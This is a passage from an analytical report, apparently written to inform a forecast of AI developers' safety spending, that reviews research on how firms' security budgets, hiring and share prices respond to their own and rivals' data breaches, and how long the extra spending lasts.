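Some firms may even benefit from the publicity. Makridis's *Some News Is Good News* tracked 43 listed firms on an index of how well business decision-makers know and regard a brand. "Brand power" rose by 22% and familiarity by 13% after an average breach, but they fell by 17% and 16% after the largest breaches. The published version, *Do data breaches damage reputation?* (2021), covers 45 companies between 2002 and 2018. It finds that the value of a firm's reputation rose by 26–29% after an average breach and fell by 5–9% after the largest and most salient ones.

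Makridis explains the gains by the idea that any publicity is good publicity, especially for a little-known firm. That makes sense for familiarity, but a rise of more than a quarter in the value of a firm's reputation is much harder to believe. Makridis compares each firm with its own past, which removes permanent differences between firms but not other changes around the same time. A growing firm, for example, attracts both admirers and hackers. The contrast between ordinary and very large breaches is more believable than either number because it agrees with Dewan and Ali's findings on severity and press coverage. If the contrast is real, reputation gives firms a reason to prevent very large breaches but hardly any reason to prevent ordinary ones. Makridis argues that firms underinvest in security as a result.

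### Whether the loss justifies more security

A hypothetical firm worth $50 billion spends $100 million a year on security. Those figures are similar in scale to Target's, which was worth about $40 billion when it announced its $100 million of upgrades. If a breach takes 0.3% off the firm's share price, slightly less than the lowest average above, the owners lose $150 million, or a year and a half of the security budget.

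That sounds like a strong argument for spending more, but the $150 million has already gone. More security is worth buying only if it prevents the next loss. If the chance of a breach is 10% a year, the expected loss is $15 million a year, and under the Gordon–Loeb ceiling of 37% the firm should add at most $5.5 million to its budget. Larger falls justify more:

| Fall in share price | Loss to owners | Expected loss per year | Most the firm should add per year |
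|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | $150m | $15m | $5.5m |
| 0.8% | $400m | $40m | $15m |
| 1.1% | $550m | $55m | $20m |
| 2.0% | $1,000m | $100m | $37m |

If the budget is $100 million, the last column also gives the percentage increase. The fall in the share price already includes the direct costs that investors expect, so there is no need to add them. If the firm thinks the yearly chance of a breach is 20%, the amounts double.

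These are upper limits for a firm that had never considered its share price when setting its security budget. A fully informed firm would not increase its budget at all. The loss in market value alone can therefore justify a modest increase after an ordinary breach and a substantial one after a major breach, but it cannot explain why a firm would double its budget unless the breach also raised the firm's estimate of the chance of another.

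The calculation leaves out the harm to customers. *Estimating the Social Cost of Corporate Data Breaches* (2026) tries to estimate the harm identity theft does to victims beyond their direct financial losses, and notes that some become seriously ill. The executives who set the budget are also partly shielded from the owners' loss, since they rarely lose their jobs over a breach and their total pay barely changes.

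In the forecast, shareholders lose 0.8% of market value after an average publicised breach (range 0.3% to 1.1%) and about 2% after a major one. The loss is treated as permanent because share prices do not recover in the following days and the longer studies are too imprecise to show whether they recover later. Under the example's assumptions, the fall in share price would justify raising security spending by at most 5% to 20% after an ordinary breach and at most 37% after a major one.

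## What firms spend after their own breach

After a publicised breach, a firm probably spends about 15% more on security than it otherwise would have. This figure is an inference, because none of the studies below had security budgets for a large group of breached firms. Researchers instead counted the security products a firm used or the security staff it advertised for, or asked managers what they had done. In the two most detailed studies, about half or more of the increase after a breach would have happened anyway.

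### Security products

Hajizada and colleagues studied 102 American organisations that publicly disclosed a ransomware attack in 2019 or 2020. They paired each one with an organisation of similar size in the same narrow industry that had disclosed no attack. A commercial database of installed technology showed what both groups used in 2018 and 2022.

The main measure is coverage of the five security functions defined by NIST, the American standards agency: identifying what needs protection, protecting it, detecting attacks, responding to them and recovering from them. A firm covers a function if it has at least one product for it. The researchers also counted how many of 12 product categories each firm had, and how many of the four they consider most important: firewalls, control of who can log in to what, protection for individual devices, and software that collects and analyses security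 logs.

| Average per firm | Attacked, 2018 → 2022 | Not attacked, 2018 → 2022 | Extra rise at attacked firms | Extra as a share of the expected level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions covered (of 5) | 1.54 → 2.42 | 1.51 → 1.93 | 0.47 | 24% |
| Categories covered (of 12) | 1.87 → 4.31 | 2.01 → 3.59 | 0.86 | 25% |
| Core categories (of 4) | 1.31 → 1.91 | 1.41 → 1.37 | 0.64 | 50% |
| Total products | 2.43 → 6.51 | 2.46 → 5.11 | 1.5 (not significant) | 30% |

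Attacked firms gained 0.88 functions, but firms with no known attack gained 0.41 over the same years, so the general trend accounts for 47% of the gain. Looking only at the attacked firms would show a rise of 57%. Without an attack, these firms would probably have covered 1.95 functions, so the remaining 0.47 is a rise of 24%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 41%.

The trend explains almost two-thirds of the growth in categories and in total products, but none of the growth in core categories, where the comparison firms did not grow. The extra rise in total products is only 1.6 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance. Hajizada and colleagues give this measure less weight because a second firewall adds to the count without filling a gap. That is sensible for judging how well protected a firm is, but a second firewall still costs money, so total products is the closest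 of the four measures to spending, as well as the least certain.

None of these measures is in dollars. A firm can widen its coverage cheaply by replacing several single-purpose products with one vendor's suite. Hajizada and colleagues report that attacked firms did move towards the largest vendors and those that sell several kinds of product, but I would not rely on that finding.

In 2022, the attacked firms averaged 7.57 products from the five largest vendors, more than their average for all security products, so the two counts must cover different things. The regression also uses logarithms in a way that gives a firm's first product from one of these vendors almost fifty times the weight of its eleventh.

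The study has only one year of data from before the attacks, so nobody can check whether the two groups had been following the same trend. The database's product categories also changed, which would bias the comparison unless the change affected both groups equally. These organisations also started with very few security products. A firm with two or three can increase its total by a large percentage by buying one more, but a big bank or technology company cannot. However, the extra coverage was still in place about two to three years after the attack, so it was more than emergency repair.

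### Job advertisements

Staff are the other large part of a security budget. *Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data Breaches*, a 2022 working paper by Bana, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, uses a database of nearly all US online job advertisements from 2010 to 2020 to compare 1,435 breached firms with almost 88,000 with no known breach. The comparison runs from six months before each breached firm's first breach to six months after it.

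In that version, a breach raised the chance that a firm advertised a cybersecurity job in a given month by 2.1 percentage points. The version published in 2025 also gives about two points. Breached firms advertised such a job in 25% of months on average, so the increase is about 8% of the usual rate. In the working paper, the increase was 1.3 points in the first quarter after the announcement and 3.4 in the second, with no significant difference beforehand.

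Most of the increase in advertisements also had causes other than the breach. Breached firms posted 3.7 cybersecurity advertisements a month before the breach and 4.9 after it, a rise of 31%. After subtracting the change at other firms, the working paper attributes only 0.4 a month to the breach, or 11%. A second method gives an estimate of 1.1, which the paper interprets as 1.1 extra advertisements. But the estimate's standard error and significance level make sense only if 1.1 is a ratio, meaning 10% more advertisements, which is close to the first method's 11%.

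Even the 11% rise in advertisements for security jobs may overstate the effect of a breach. Advertisements for jobs unrelated to security, law or public relations rose by 15.6 a month on a base of 160, or about 10%. That rise is not statistically significant, but it is almost the same proportion as for security jobs, so breached firms may have been hiring more people of every kind.

Comparing types of breach gives better evidence that the breach itself mattered. The chance of a cybersecurity advertisement rose by 3.6 percentage points after hacking or card fraud. It rose by 1.1 points after the loss of paper documents or portable devices, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. General growth should have produced similar rises in both groups. The difference between the two estimates is about 1.9 times its standard error, so this evidence is good but not conclusive.

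The working paper also defines cybersecurity jobs broadly, counting database administrators and computer systems analysts, many of whom do little security work. For information security analysts alone, the rise was 0.8 points. But advertisements can understate a firm's response because they miss contractors and the retraining of existing staff.

An 11% rise in advertisements can mean a much smaller rise in staff. Suppose a firm with 100 security workers normally hires 20 a year to replace those who leave. If it hires 11% faster for six months, it gains about one extra worker, or 1% of its team. The team would end up 11% larger only if the firm kept hiring 11% faster for many years while people left at the same rate.

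The 2025 version estimates that the average breached firm was willing to spend an extra $61,961 a year on wages for security, public relations and legal workers combined. That would be at most 6% of a $1 million security budget, or 0.3% of a $24 million one, which was the average in a survey described in BetaNews' *Cybersecurity budgets increase but so do incidents*. This estimate is hard to reconcile with the 2022 figures, which imply more than two extra cybersecurity job advertisements over six months. If firms filled all those jobs, $61,961 would leave about $26,000 for each worker. The published estimate is presumably based on a smaller increase in hiring.

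### Lawyers, publicists and public attention

Firms also hired people to manage the consequences. In the 2022 version, a firm's chance of advertising a legal or public relations job rose by 2.1 percentage points, the same increase as for cybersecurity jobs, and by 3.9 points in the second quarter. The number of these advertisements did not change significantly. The 2025 version adds that firms often recruited public relations staff before security staff.

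Firms favored cybersecurity hiring over legal and public relations hiring when a breach drew a lot of public attention. Bana and colleagues measured attention by how much the share of news stories mentioning both the firm and a breach rose in the month of the announcement, and they did the same for Google searches. The chance that a firm advertised a cybersecurity job rose by 6.6 percentage points where press attention jumped most, and by 6.0 where search attention jumped most. Legal and public relations hiring did not change significantly in either case. After breaches that drew little attention, both types of hiring rose slightly and by similar amounts. These figures come from the 2022 version of the paper.

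The severity of the breach, rather than press attention, could explain the difference, as it could with share prices. Bana and colleagues found that, apart from 21 breaches of more than a million records, press attention was almost unrelated to the number of records lost, with a correlation of 0.09. That makes severity a less likely explanation, but the number of records is a crude measure of it. A small breach that exposes very poor security may attract reporters and also take a lot of work to fix.

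They also cite a study of share prices in which the median firm lost $347 million in market value after announcing a breach, but only $85 million when other news was unusually heavy. The amount of other news does not depend on how bad the breach was, although firms may choose a busy day on purpose. This is some evidence that attention to a breach matters apart from its severity, at least to investors.

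The rise was 6.6 points after widely covered breaches and 3.6 points after hacking and card fraud generally, so a widely covered breach seems to produce nearly twice the usual hiring response. The true ratio may be lower, because firms that make the news are often large ones that already advertise security jobs in more months.

The working paper found no response in manufacturing, construction and other industries that produce goods. But only about 64 of the breached firms were in those industries, too few to rule out a response.

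### Plans and actions

Surveys of managers differ widely on how many firms increase security spending after a breach. IBM, which sells security products and services, sponsors a yearly study of breached organisations by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm. In the latest edition, 64% of 602 organisations said they planned to increase security spending after their breach (IBM, 2026). Shaikh and Siponen found that only about 4% of 722 British firms reported having increased security spending since their most disruptive breach.

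Part of the gap comes from comparing planned spending with actual spending. The breaches also differed greatly in cost. IBM puts the average at $4.99 million, while a typical breach in the British data cost around £1,000, an amount that would lead few firms to reopen their budgets.

In Britain, firms were more likely to increase security spending after costlier breaches. Shaikh and Siponen used a scale of 12 cost bands, and each step up raised the odds of an increase by about 27%. For a firm with a 4% chance of increasing spending after a breach costing £1,000 to £5,000, that implies a chance of about 12% after one costing £100,000 to £500,000. The response was also stronger when an outsider had discovered the breach, but that estimate is only 1.7 times its standard error. All these estimates rest on roughly 30 firms that reported an increase, and the study has no comparison group of firms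 without a breach.

The 64% also means little without a comparison, because security chiefs often get more money in an ordinary year. *Average Cyber Budget Reaches 5 Year Low, CISOs Discuss* (Alger, 2025) reports that 62% did in 2024 and 47% in 2025. If IBM's respondents were otherwise similar, the breach would have raised the share by 2 to 17 points. This is only a rough guide, since the surveys cover different organisations. IBM's announcement also does not give the size of the planned increases.

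In a follow-up survey by IBM in May 2026, 85% of organisations said they planned to spend more after learning what the most advanced AI models could do in cyberattacks. Every organisation in the survey had already had a breach, so this is weak evidence for IBM's view that organisations have begun to act before an incident. IBM also reports that news can be a stronger trigger for spending than a breach, but only 356 of the 456 organisations that answered knew about these models. If the 85% refers to those 356, it amounts to 66% of everyone who answered, about the same as the 64% after a breach.

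Other surveys of what drives budgets also come from firms with something to sell. In research for the security company Optiv, described in the BetaNews article, 67% of respondents used risk and threat assessments to set their budgets, up from 53% in 2024. The *2026 Cybersecurity Study* from the consultancy ISG attributes an average budget increase of 5% in 2026 to wider threats, AI-related risk and demands for resilience. Neither survey isolates the effect of a firm's own breach.

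Much of what firms do after a breach costs little. In the latest British government survey, DSIT asked businesses what they had done since their worst breach. Of the 175 whose breach had a material outcome, such as lost data or money, 41% had made technical changes such as updating antivirus software, 33% had trained or communicated with staff, and 18% had made governance changes such as increased monitoring. 14% had done nothing. Among all breached businesses, including those that suffered no harm, 61% took some action, and training was the most common kind, according to the law blog Alston Privacy. A firm can update its antivirus software and send a warning to all staff in an afternoon, so a large share of firms could take action while spending almost nothing extra.

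### Where the money comes from

A firm can spend more on security without raising its total budget, by moving money or people from other work. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Data Breach on IT Investment*, compared breached firms with similar ones and found that IT investment became more intensive after a breach, while new IT investments fell. They attribute the fall to "threat rigidity", the tendency of organisations under threat to become cautious and resist change. The fall was smaller at firms that valued innovation highly.

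This fits a firm that postpones a new system and has its engineers secure the old one. It also means total IT spending is a poor measure of the security response, because it combines an increase in security work with a decrease in work on new systems.

The evidence on research budgets is contradictory. Rana, Singh and colleagues (2025) followed 355 listed American firms from 2004 to 2024 and estimated that research and development spending as a share of sales fell by 2 to 3 percentage points in the two to five years after a firm had to disclose a breach. They argue that firms cut risky long-term projects to show investors and customers that they are prioritizing stability.

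A fall that large is hard to believe, because the average firm in the sample spent 11% of sales on research and would have cut that by about a fifth to a quarter. In the most detailed version of the estimate, high-technology firms cut a further 13 percentage points of sales, more than the average firm's entire research budget. Tosun, in the studies of market value, estimated a much smaller fall of 0.3% of total assets.

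By contrast, a study of 1,014 American breaches between 2021 and 2024 found that after repeated breaches, firms usually increased research or advertising, borrowed less and invested more in security, according to *How data breaches inform company methods and policies*, a summary of the work by the university UCCS. These studies do not settle whether firms cut research to pay for security after a breach.

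### Whether the spending prevents the next breach

According to Gandal and colleagues, Kwon and Johnson found that healthcare organisations that had invested in security before their first breach were less likely to have another. Hajizada and colleagues add that these early investors spent less on notifying the people affected. These findings don't show that money spent after a breach was wasted.

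What firms buy may matter as much as when they buy it. Bana and colleagues cite research on American hospitals by Angst and colleagues, who found that adopting security technology symbolically, mainly to look responsible, prevented fewer breaches than adopting it substantively.

The best evidence that ordinary precautions work is the Israeli survey that Gandal and colleagues analysed. Only 37% of the firms had all six basic precautions: strong passwords, prompt updates, a second proof of identity at login, malware detection, software that its maker still supports, and encryption. Gandal and colleagues estimate that, in addition to the benefit of these six, raising the total number of precautions from 13 to 18 out of 20 lowers a large, exposed firm's chance of an incident within a year from 81% to 58%.

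These estimates rest on a small difference between two groups of firms. Firms that had fully followed the government's guidance had on average 15.8 precautions and a 42% chance of an incident, while the others had 14.7 precautions and a 49% chance. After adjusting for other differences between the firms, the method treats the remaining difference in incidents as the effect of the extra precaution. But a firm conscientious enough to work through 140 pages of official guidance probably also trains its staff better and configures its software more carefully, so the true benefit of each precaution is likely to be smaller than estimated. The estimates also count any attack the firm had to handle as an incident, and only about one in ten of the firms with incidents reported harm.

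If the Israeli estimates are right, each further precaution lowers the yearly chance of an incident by almost 5 percentage points. Attacked firms in the American ransomware study added, on average, just under one product category more than they otherwise would have. A category is not quite a precaution, but the comparison suggests that the extra spending lowers a firm's yearly risk by a few percentage points. That reduction is worthwhile but far too small to prevent most repeat incidents, and no single firm could detect it in its own record.

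Replacing managers seems to do less to prevent another breach. In *Learning from Digital Failures?*, Say and Vasudeva (2020) studied listed American firms between 2005 and 2016. In their main estimates, a breach made a firm about five times as likely to sell a subsidiary in an unrelated industry and about ten times as likely to replace its chief technology officer. Selling such subsidiaries reduced the risk of another breach, which they attribute to firms becoming simpler and their systems more uniform. Replacing the chief technology officer had no significant effect, and they suggest that these executives were often scapegoats.

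The tenfold figure deserves little trust. The raw correlation between having a breach and replacing the technology chief is 0.003, so the result depends almost entirely on the model's adjustments. The estimate is no longer statistically significant in the version of the model with the most variables. The finding about subsidiaries is more robust, and it shows that a firm can become safer without buying any security, which a forecast of spending would miss.

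Repeat breaches are common, but they are weak evidence that spending after a breach doesn't work. According to the UCCS summary, firms were more likely to suffer several breaches if they were large or spent heavily on research, advertising and equipment. Such firms are attractive targets and would have had more breaches whatever they did after the first. In Britain, the median business that suffered a cybercrime suffered three within a year and the average was 19, but DSIT found that most of these were phishing, so the figures mainly reflect how many phishing messages criminals send.

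### The response size for the forecast

Together, the product and hiring studies give a rough estimate of how much a firm's security budget rises after a breach. Suppose a firm spends half its security budget on products and services and half on staff, and the cost of products rises in line with the functions they cover. The ransomware study implies that the first half rises by 24%. The hiring study implies that the second half rises by 1% in the first six months, and by up to 11% if the faster hiring continues. The whole budget would then rise by about 13% to 18%.

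The estimated increase ranges from about 4%, at the low end of the confidence interval for coverage and with hardly any extra staff, to about 26%, at the high end and with the full increase in staff. The British survey suggests that minor breaches produce almost no increase, so these figures apply only to breaches serious enough to become public.

The hiring evidence supports a larger figure for a widely covered incident, because hiring responded nearly twice as strongly to such breaches as to hacking and card fraud in general. This assumes that publicity affects purchases as strongly as it affects hiring, which nobody has tested.

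The forecast therefore assumes that firms raise security spending by 15% of baseline after an ordinary publicised breach (range 5% to 25%) and by 25% after a salient one (range 10% to 45%). Both figures count only substantive spending and exclude general growth in security budgets. Most of the increase should begin about three months after the announcement.

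## How long the extra spending lasts

Very little direct evidence shows how long a breached firm keeps spending more on security. The hiring data from Bana and colleagues stop six months after the announcement, when the effect is still growing. Hajizada and colleagues compared firms before a ransomware attack and two to three years after it, with no measurements in between. Their database also has entries for 2020, but they often could not tell whether these came before or after the attack. Tosun followed firms for five years but did not look at security budgets.

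The evidence on how long the extra spending lasts is limited to one year of company accounts, a British survey repeated with the same organisations, and studies of what households and companies do after other rare disasters.

### The first year

Mutallimov and colleagues come closest to showing how spending changes over time after an attack. They matched listed American firms hit by 338 attacks with similar firms that had no attack, and compared the two groups' quarterly accounts. Attacked firms' overheads, which include office staff, marketing, lawyers and much else, were 3.5% higher than expected in the quarter of the attack, 7.1% two quarters later and 5.6% after a year.

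If the drop from 7.1% to 5.6% is real and continues at the same rate, half of the increase disappears in about a year and a half. But the 5.6% estimate has a standard error of 3.3 points, so the true effect after a year could be anything from zero to about 12%, and the increase may have lasted or already disappeared.

Most of the extra spending probably did not go on security. The median attacked firm had overheads of $207 million a quarter, so an extra 5.6% comes to about $46 million a year. That is nearly twice the average security budget of $24 million in the survey BetaNews described. The samples differ, but lawyers, consultants and other costs of the attack must account for much of the rise, unless the estimate is too high.

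A year after a data breach, firms' total liabilities were still 12.6% higher than expected, with no sign of a decline, but after ransomware attacks there was no clear increase at any point. Mutallimov and colleagues think firms borrow after a data breach to pay for repairs and better systems. However, for a firm with $2 billion of liabilities, 12.6% is about $250 million, far more than a security upgrade would normally cost.

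### Organisations interviewed twice

The UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026) has interviewed medium-sized and large businesses and high-income charities every year since 2021. It compares what each organisation reported doing at its first and second interviews.

| Practice | Started, of those without it | Stopped, of those with it |
|---|---|---|
| Paying for threat intelligence | 21% | 37% |
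| Vulnerability audit | 34% | 27% |
| Security monitoring tools | 40% | 19% |
| Risk assessment | 44% | 17% |
| All five basic technical controls | 42% | 23% |

These rates give a rough estimate of how long an incident's effect lasts. Suppose an incident leads 100 organisations to adopt monitoring tools they would not otherwise have had. By the next interview, 81 still use them. But 40 of 100 similar organisations that had no such tools have also adopted them, so the incident's effect has shrunk from 100 organisations to 41. Across the five practices in the table, between 35% and 42% of the effect would remain by the next interview. If the interviews were a year apart, the effect would halve in eight to ten months.

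Much of this fading happens because other organisations catch up. A breached firm can lose its lead without ever cutting its budget, because the breach only made it buy something a year or two early. The forecast counts this as fading because it measures extra spending against what the firm would have spent without the breach.

The true half-life is probably longer. If one manager tells the interviewer that the firm pays for threat intelligence and a colleague says a year later that it doesn't, the survey records a change that never happened. The calculation also assumes all organisations are alike, though some would always have these tools and others never would. And it counts only whether an organisation does something, not how much it spends.

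The ransomware study gives a reason to reject a fade this fast. With a half-life of nine months, only a tenth of the original effect would remain two and a half years after an attack. Attacked firms still covered 0.47 more security functions than expected at that point, so the original effect would have had to be 4.7 extra functions. Added to the 1.5 they started with, that makes 6.2 functions, but there are only five. Either some of the increase lasts, or it fades more slowly.

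In the British survey, the rate of starting threat intelligence divided by the rate of stopping it was 0.9 among organisations that had suffered a harmful incident, 0.5 after a harmless one and 0.3 after none. The UK government report cites differences like these as a sign that organisations react to incidents.

That reading is shaky, because the ratio depends on how common a practice already is. If 21% of organisations without threat intelligence start using it and 37% of those with it stop, the share using it would settle at 36%, the same as the share of businesses that had it in 2024. The ratio would then be 0.57 even though use isn't declining. Large businesses suffer more harmful incidents and also use more security tools, so their ratio would be higher even if incidents had no effect on tool use.

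Among these organisations, 57% of those that had suffered a harmful incident before the first interview reported another at the second, compared with 16% of those that had suffered no incident at all. Some of the security spending that appears to last may therefore be a response to new incidents. If so, the security figures may overstate how long the extra spending would last at an AI developer that has one salient incident and then no more.

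### Flood insurance

The best measurement of how extra spending fades after a rare disaster comes from flood insurance in the United States. Ordinary home insurance there excludes flood damage, so homeowners decide each year whether to buy a separate policy from a government programme. In *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, Gallagher (2013) used records of every such policy to compare communities hit by large floods with others in the same state and year.

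The number of flood insurance policies per person rose by 8% in the year of a flood. It peaked a year later at 9% above its pre-flood level, then fell steadily. After nine years, Gallagher could no longer distinguish the effect from zero. He found no sign of a rise before the flood, and communities that flooded again had the same rise and fall.

The programme sets its prices nationally and does not charge people more because their home has flooded. Gallagher estimates that 97% of policyholders bought insurance by choice. The change in purchases therefore mostly reflects how worried people were.

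A homeowner who used all the available information would hardly have reacted, because one more flood adds little to the decades of records most communities have. Gallagher simulated homeowners who learned from fifty years of floods, but the simulation did not reproduce the pattern. The data fit a model in which people give recent floods much more weight than old ones. This is evidence against the pure learning model, in which the spending gap between a breached firm and an identical unbreached one never closes.

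The extra insurance may fade because people forget the flood or because those who remember it move away. It disappeared quickly in communities with growing populations but stayed close to its peak in shrinking ones, which suggests that newcomers who had not seen the flood did not buy insurance. But when Gallagher sorted counties by how many people moved in each year, the difference was not significant. Turnover is probably only part of the explanation.

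Gallagher does not report a half-life, but it works out to roughly four years from the figures. If the effect fell in a straight line from 9% in the first year to zero in the tenth, it would halve in four and a half years. If it instead fell by a constant proportion each year and reached 2% after nine years, too small to detect, the half-life would be 3.7 years. The lasting share would be about zero in both cases.

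Purchases also rose in communities that escaped the flood but received the same local television news. The increase was about a third as large as in the flooded communities and ended sooner, after six years.

Part of the security spending after a breach pays for one-time repairs, so that part should fade much faster than spending on flood insurance, which costs about the same every year. The rest may last longer than flood insurance, because a homeowner can just stop paying the premium, while a firm that wants to cut security may have to dismiss staff or explain the cut to an auditor. Homeowners also bought as much insurance after less costly floods as after costlier ones, whereas British firms responded more to costlier breaches.

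### Drug companies and NASA

Companies forget as well. *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (2015) argues that a serious error pushes a company towards safety and away from efficiency or innovation. The effect then weakens, the other goals return, and the company makes another serious error. Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler developed this theory from NASA's two shuttle disasters, *Challenger* in 1986 and *Columbia* in 2003, and tested it on drug companies.

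*On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (UT Austin News, 2016) describes a study of 146 companies, 48 of which had a serious drug error between 1997 and 2004. A serious error meant withdrawing a drug for safety reasons, failing to get one approved or having to add a prominent warning to the label. After an error, companies applied for fewer patents, tested drugs more and published more articles on new clinical trials. These changes faded with time.

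The study supports the idea that companies lose interest in safety after a scare, but it is a poor guide to how quickly. Eight years is a short time to observe a slow decline, and the study measures patents, tests and articles rather than money. Regulators may demand more trials after a safety problem, so some of the extra testing may have ended because the trials were complete, not because companies lost interest. Similarly, part of the extra security spending after a breach ends because the investigators have finished their work.

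We can't estimate a half-life from the seventeen years between the shuttle disasters either, because an organisation can lose most of its caution in three years and go another fourteen before an accident exposes the loss.

Liu and Triantis simulated the theory in *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on “Serious” Errors*. In their model, attention to safety falls by a constant fraction each month unless another error occurs, so it has a fixed half-life. They assumed this pattern rather than measuring it. They also cite Madsen and Desai's study of orbital launches, which found that organisations lose what they learn from failures more slowly than what they learn from successes.

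### What keeps the spending up and what brings it down

Staff are probably the most durable part of the increase. Suppose a firm hires ten extra engineers after a breach and a fifth of them leave each year. The increase lasts if the firm replaces them, but if it leaves the posts empty, half of the increase is gone in about three years without any layoffs. A hiring freeze can therefore reverse the increase even if nobody decides to spend less on security.

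A three-year contract holds spending level until it expires, when the firm reviews all of it at once, so one firm's spending may drop in steps even if the average across many firms falls smoothly. Gallagher suggests multi-year or automatically renewing policies to keep flood insurance at the level people choose just after a flood. Cyber insurance already seems to work this way. Of the British organisations with a dedicated policy, 98% still had some kind of cyber cover at the next interview.

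Outside standards may do less to sustain spending than one would expect. In the same survey, 20% of organisations that followed at least one of three recognised security standards no longer followed any at the second interview, about the same as the 19% that gave up monitoring tools. But the survey covered adherence to standards, not certification, and a formal audit may be harder to abandon. A legal duty should last longest, because it applies even to managers who have never heard of the breach.

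Spending on one-off repairs ends first. Subscriptions that a manager can cancel without breaking anything are probably cut next, which may be why threat intelligence had the highest dropout rate of the five British practices listed above. Haunschild and colleagues list staff turnover, long periods without an error, reorganisations, new leaders and pressure from investors among the causes of forgetting. Quiet years are especially awkward for a security team because the accounts look the same whether the team prevented breaches or wasn't needed.

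### Calculating the lasting share and the half-life

A hypothetical firm would spend $100 million a year on security without a breach, and raises this by 30% after one. Of the extra $30 million, $12 million (40%) pays for permanent staff and yearly audits. The other $18 million pays for repairs, consultants and projects, and this spending halves each year.

| Years after the peak | Permanent part | Fading part | Extra spending |
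|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $12m | $18m | $30m |
| 1 | $12m | $9m | $21m |
| 2 | $12m | $4.5m | $16.5m |
| 3 | $12m | $2.25m | $14.25m |

After three years the firm spends about 14% more than it would have done without the breach.

A researcher can use three yearly figures to estimate how quickly the extra spending fades and how much of it lasts. In this example, it starts at $30 million, then falls by $9 million in the first year and $4.5 million in the second. The second fall is half the first, so the temporary part has a half-life of one year. If the falls keep halving, the later ones will add up to another $4.5 million, leaving $12 million, or 40% of the original rise.

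Two figures can't determine both the share of the extra spending that lasts and the half-life of the rest. Suppose spending was $30 million above a $100 million baseline at the peak and $14.25 million above it three years later. A lasting share of 40% and a half-life of one year fit these figures, but so do a lasting share of zero and a half-life of 2.8 years. Ten years after the peak, spending would be 12% above baseline in the first case and 2.5% in the second. The ransomware study provides even less data, with a figure for two to three years after the attack but none for the peak.

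The evidence therefore allows a very wide range:

| Assumption | Lasting share | Half-life of the rest | Left after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly repairs | 10% | 6 months | 33% | 11% | 10% |
| Worked example | 40% | 1 year | 70% | 48% | 42% |
| Like flood insurance | 0% | 4 years | 84% | 59% | 42% |
| Central estimate | 40% | 2 years | 82% | 61% | 51% |
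| Mostly staff and legal duties | 80% | 4 years | 97% | 92% | 88% |

The central estimate is a judgement. It uses a half-life for the extra spending between the eight to ten months that the British survey implies and the four years for flood insurance. The share of the extra spending that lasts is above zero, the figure for flood insurance, because firms hire staff and take on legal duties. It is below the 100% expected under the pure learning model because neither households nor drug companies behaved as that model predicts. The estimate is also compatible with the ransomware study, since it implies that attacked firms would have covered about 0.7 extra functions at the peak, which is plausible.

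The 15% response to an ordinary breach relies partly on the ransomware study, which measured firms after some of the extra spending had probably faded. The true peak may therefore be higher, and applying the full fade to 15% may make the estimates for later years slightly too low. This is another reason to prefer a half-life of two years to one.

The forecast assumes that 40% of the spending increase lasts (range 10% to 80%) and that the rest fades with a half-life of two years (range six months to four years). The fading starts when spending peaks, probably six to twelve months after the incident. Three years after the peak, a 15% rise after an ordinary breach has shrunk to about 9% of baseline, and a 25% rise after a salient incident has shrunk to about 15%. If the initial rises stay the same but the other two assumptions vary across their ranges, the increase remaining after three years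 is about 2% to 14% of baseline for an ordinary breach and 3% to 23% for a salient one.

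## What firms do after a rival is breached

AI has only a few leading developers, so after an incident at one of them, other firms hold most of the industry's safety budget. The forecast therefore requires the ratio of the percentage rise in a rival's safety budget to the percentage rise at the firm that had the incident.

Nobody has measured this ratio with security budgets. Researchers have instead studied rivals' accounting controls, cash, share prices and annual reports.

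### Controls and cash

*The Role of Peer Events in Corporate Governance* (Ashraf, 2022) provides the best evidence that rivals respond usefully to a breach. After a peer was breached, firms that had not been breached themselves later reported fewer material weaknesses, which are flaws in a firm's controls serious enough to let a significant error into its accounts. The result was similar for weaknesses in IT controls alone. These firms were also more likely to have a cybersecurity expert in top management.

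The drop in reported weaknesses probably reflects real repairs rather than less careful checking. *The economic cost of cybersecurity breaches* (Haislip, Kolev and colleagues, 2019) found that auditors charged firms more in a year when another firm in their industry disclosed a breach. If the higher fees paid for more testing, auditors should have found more weaknesses, though the fees may just compensate auditors for extra risk. Neither finding shows how much rivals spent on security. Better controls over the accounts don't necessarily protect customer data, and one expert's salary is a small part of a large firm's security budget.

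After Equifax announced its breach in September 2017, the chief executive of Fair Isaac, a credit scoring company, said the breach had not compromised Fair Isaac's own operations. The breach still led Fair Isaac to hire a new chief information officer and invest more in cybersecurity. In *Cybersecurity breaches and cash holdings*, Garg (2020) uses this example to introduce a study of how much cash firms hold after attacks between 2005 and 2017.

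Attacked firms increased their cash from 23% of assets to 26.87%, and the increase lasted up to three years. Firms in the same industry, suppliers of attacked firms, and firms headquartered within 100 miles also built up cash. Garg describes this as a precaution. But this cash has not been spent on security, and a firm saving for lawsuits may have less left to spend on it.

Some of the increase in cash may also have nothing to do with breaches. When hackers attacked an unlisted subsidiary, similar firms built up cash but the parent did not, even though a parent should learn more from the breach than a rival does. The increase among nearby firms could come from a local boom that left every company in the area with more cash.

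### Rivals' share prices

A breach can lower a rival's share price if investors decide that the rival is vulnerable too, or raise it if they expect the rival to win customers from the breached firm.

Haislip and colleagues studied 353 breaches disclosed between 2010 and early 2018 and, for each breach, an average of 33 listed rivals from the same narrow industry. Over three days, the rivals lost 0.13% relative to the market, compared with 0.18% for the breached firms. The rivals' combined losses were about $148 million per breach. Over sixteen trading days, from five days before the announcement to ten days after it, rivals lost 0.76%, or more than $840 million in total.

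The sixteen-day figure makes the result less convincing, because the loss per day is almost the same in both windows, at 0.045% and 0.048%. If the news had caused the fall, most of it should have come around the announcement. A steady loss that begins a week earlier looks more like shares that were already trailing the market.

The statistical tests also overstate significance because they treat 11,508 returns as independent, although many belong to firms in the same industry on the same days. When Haislip and colleagues repeated the tests with samples of 353 returns, only the sixteen-day loss remained significant in every version.

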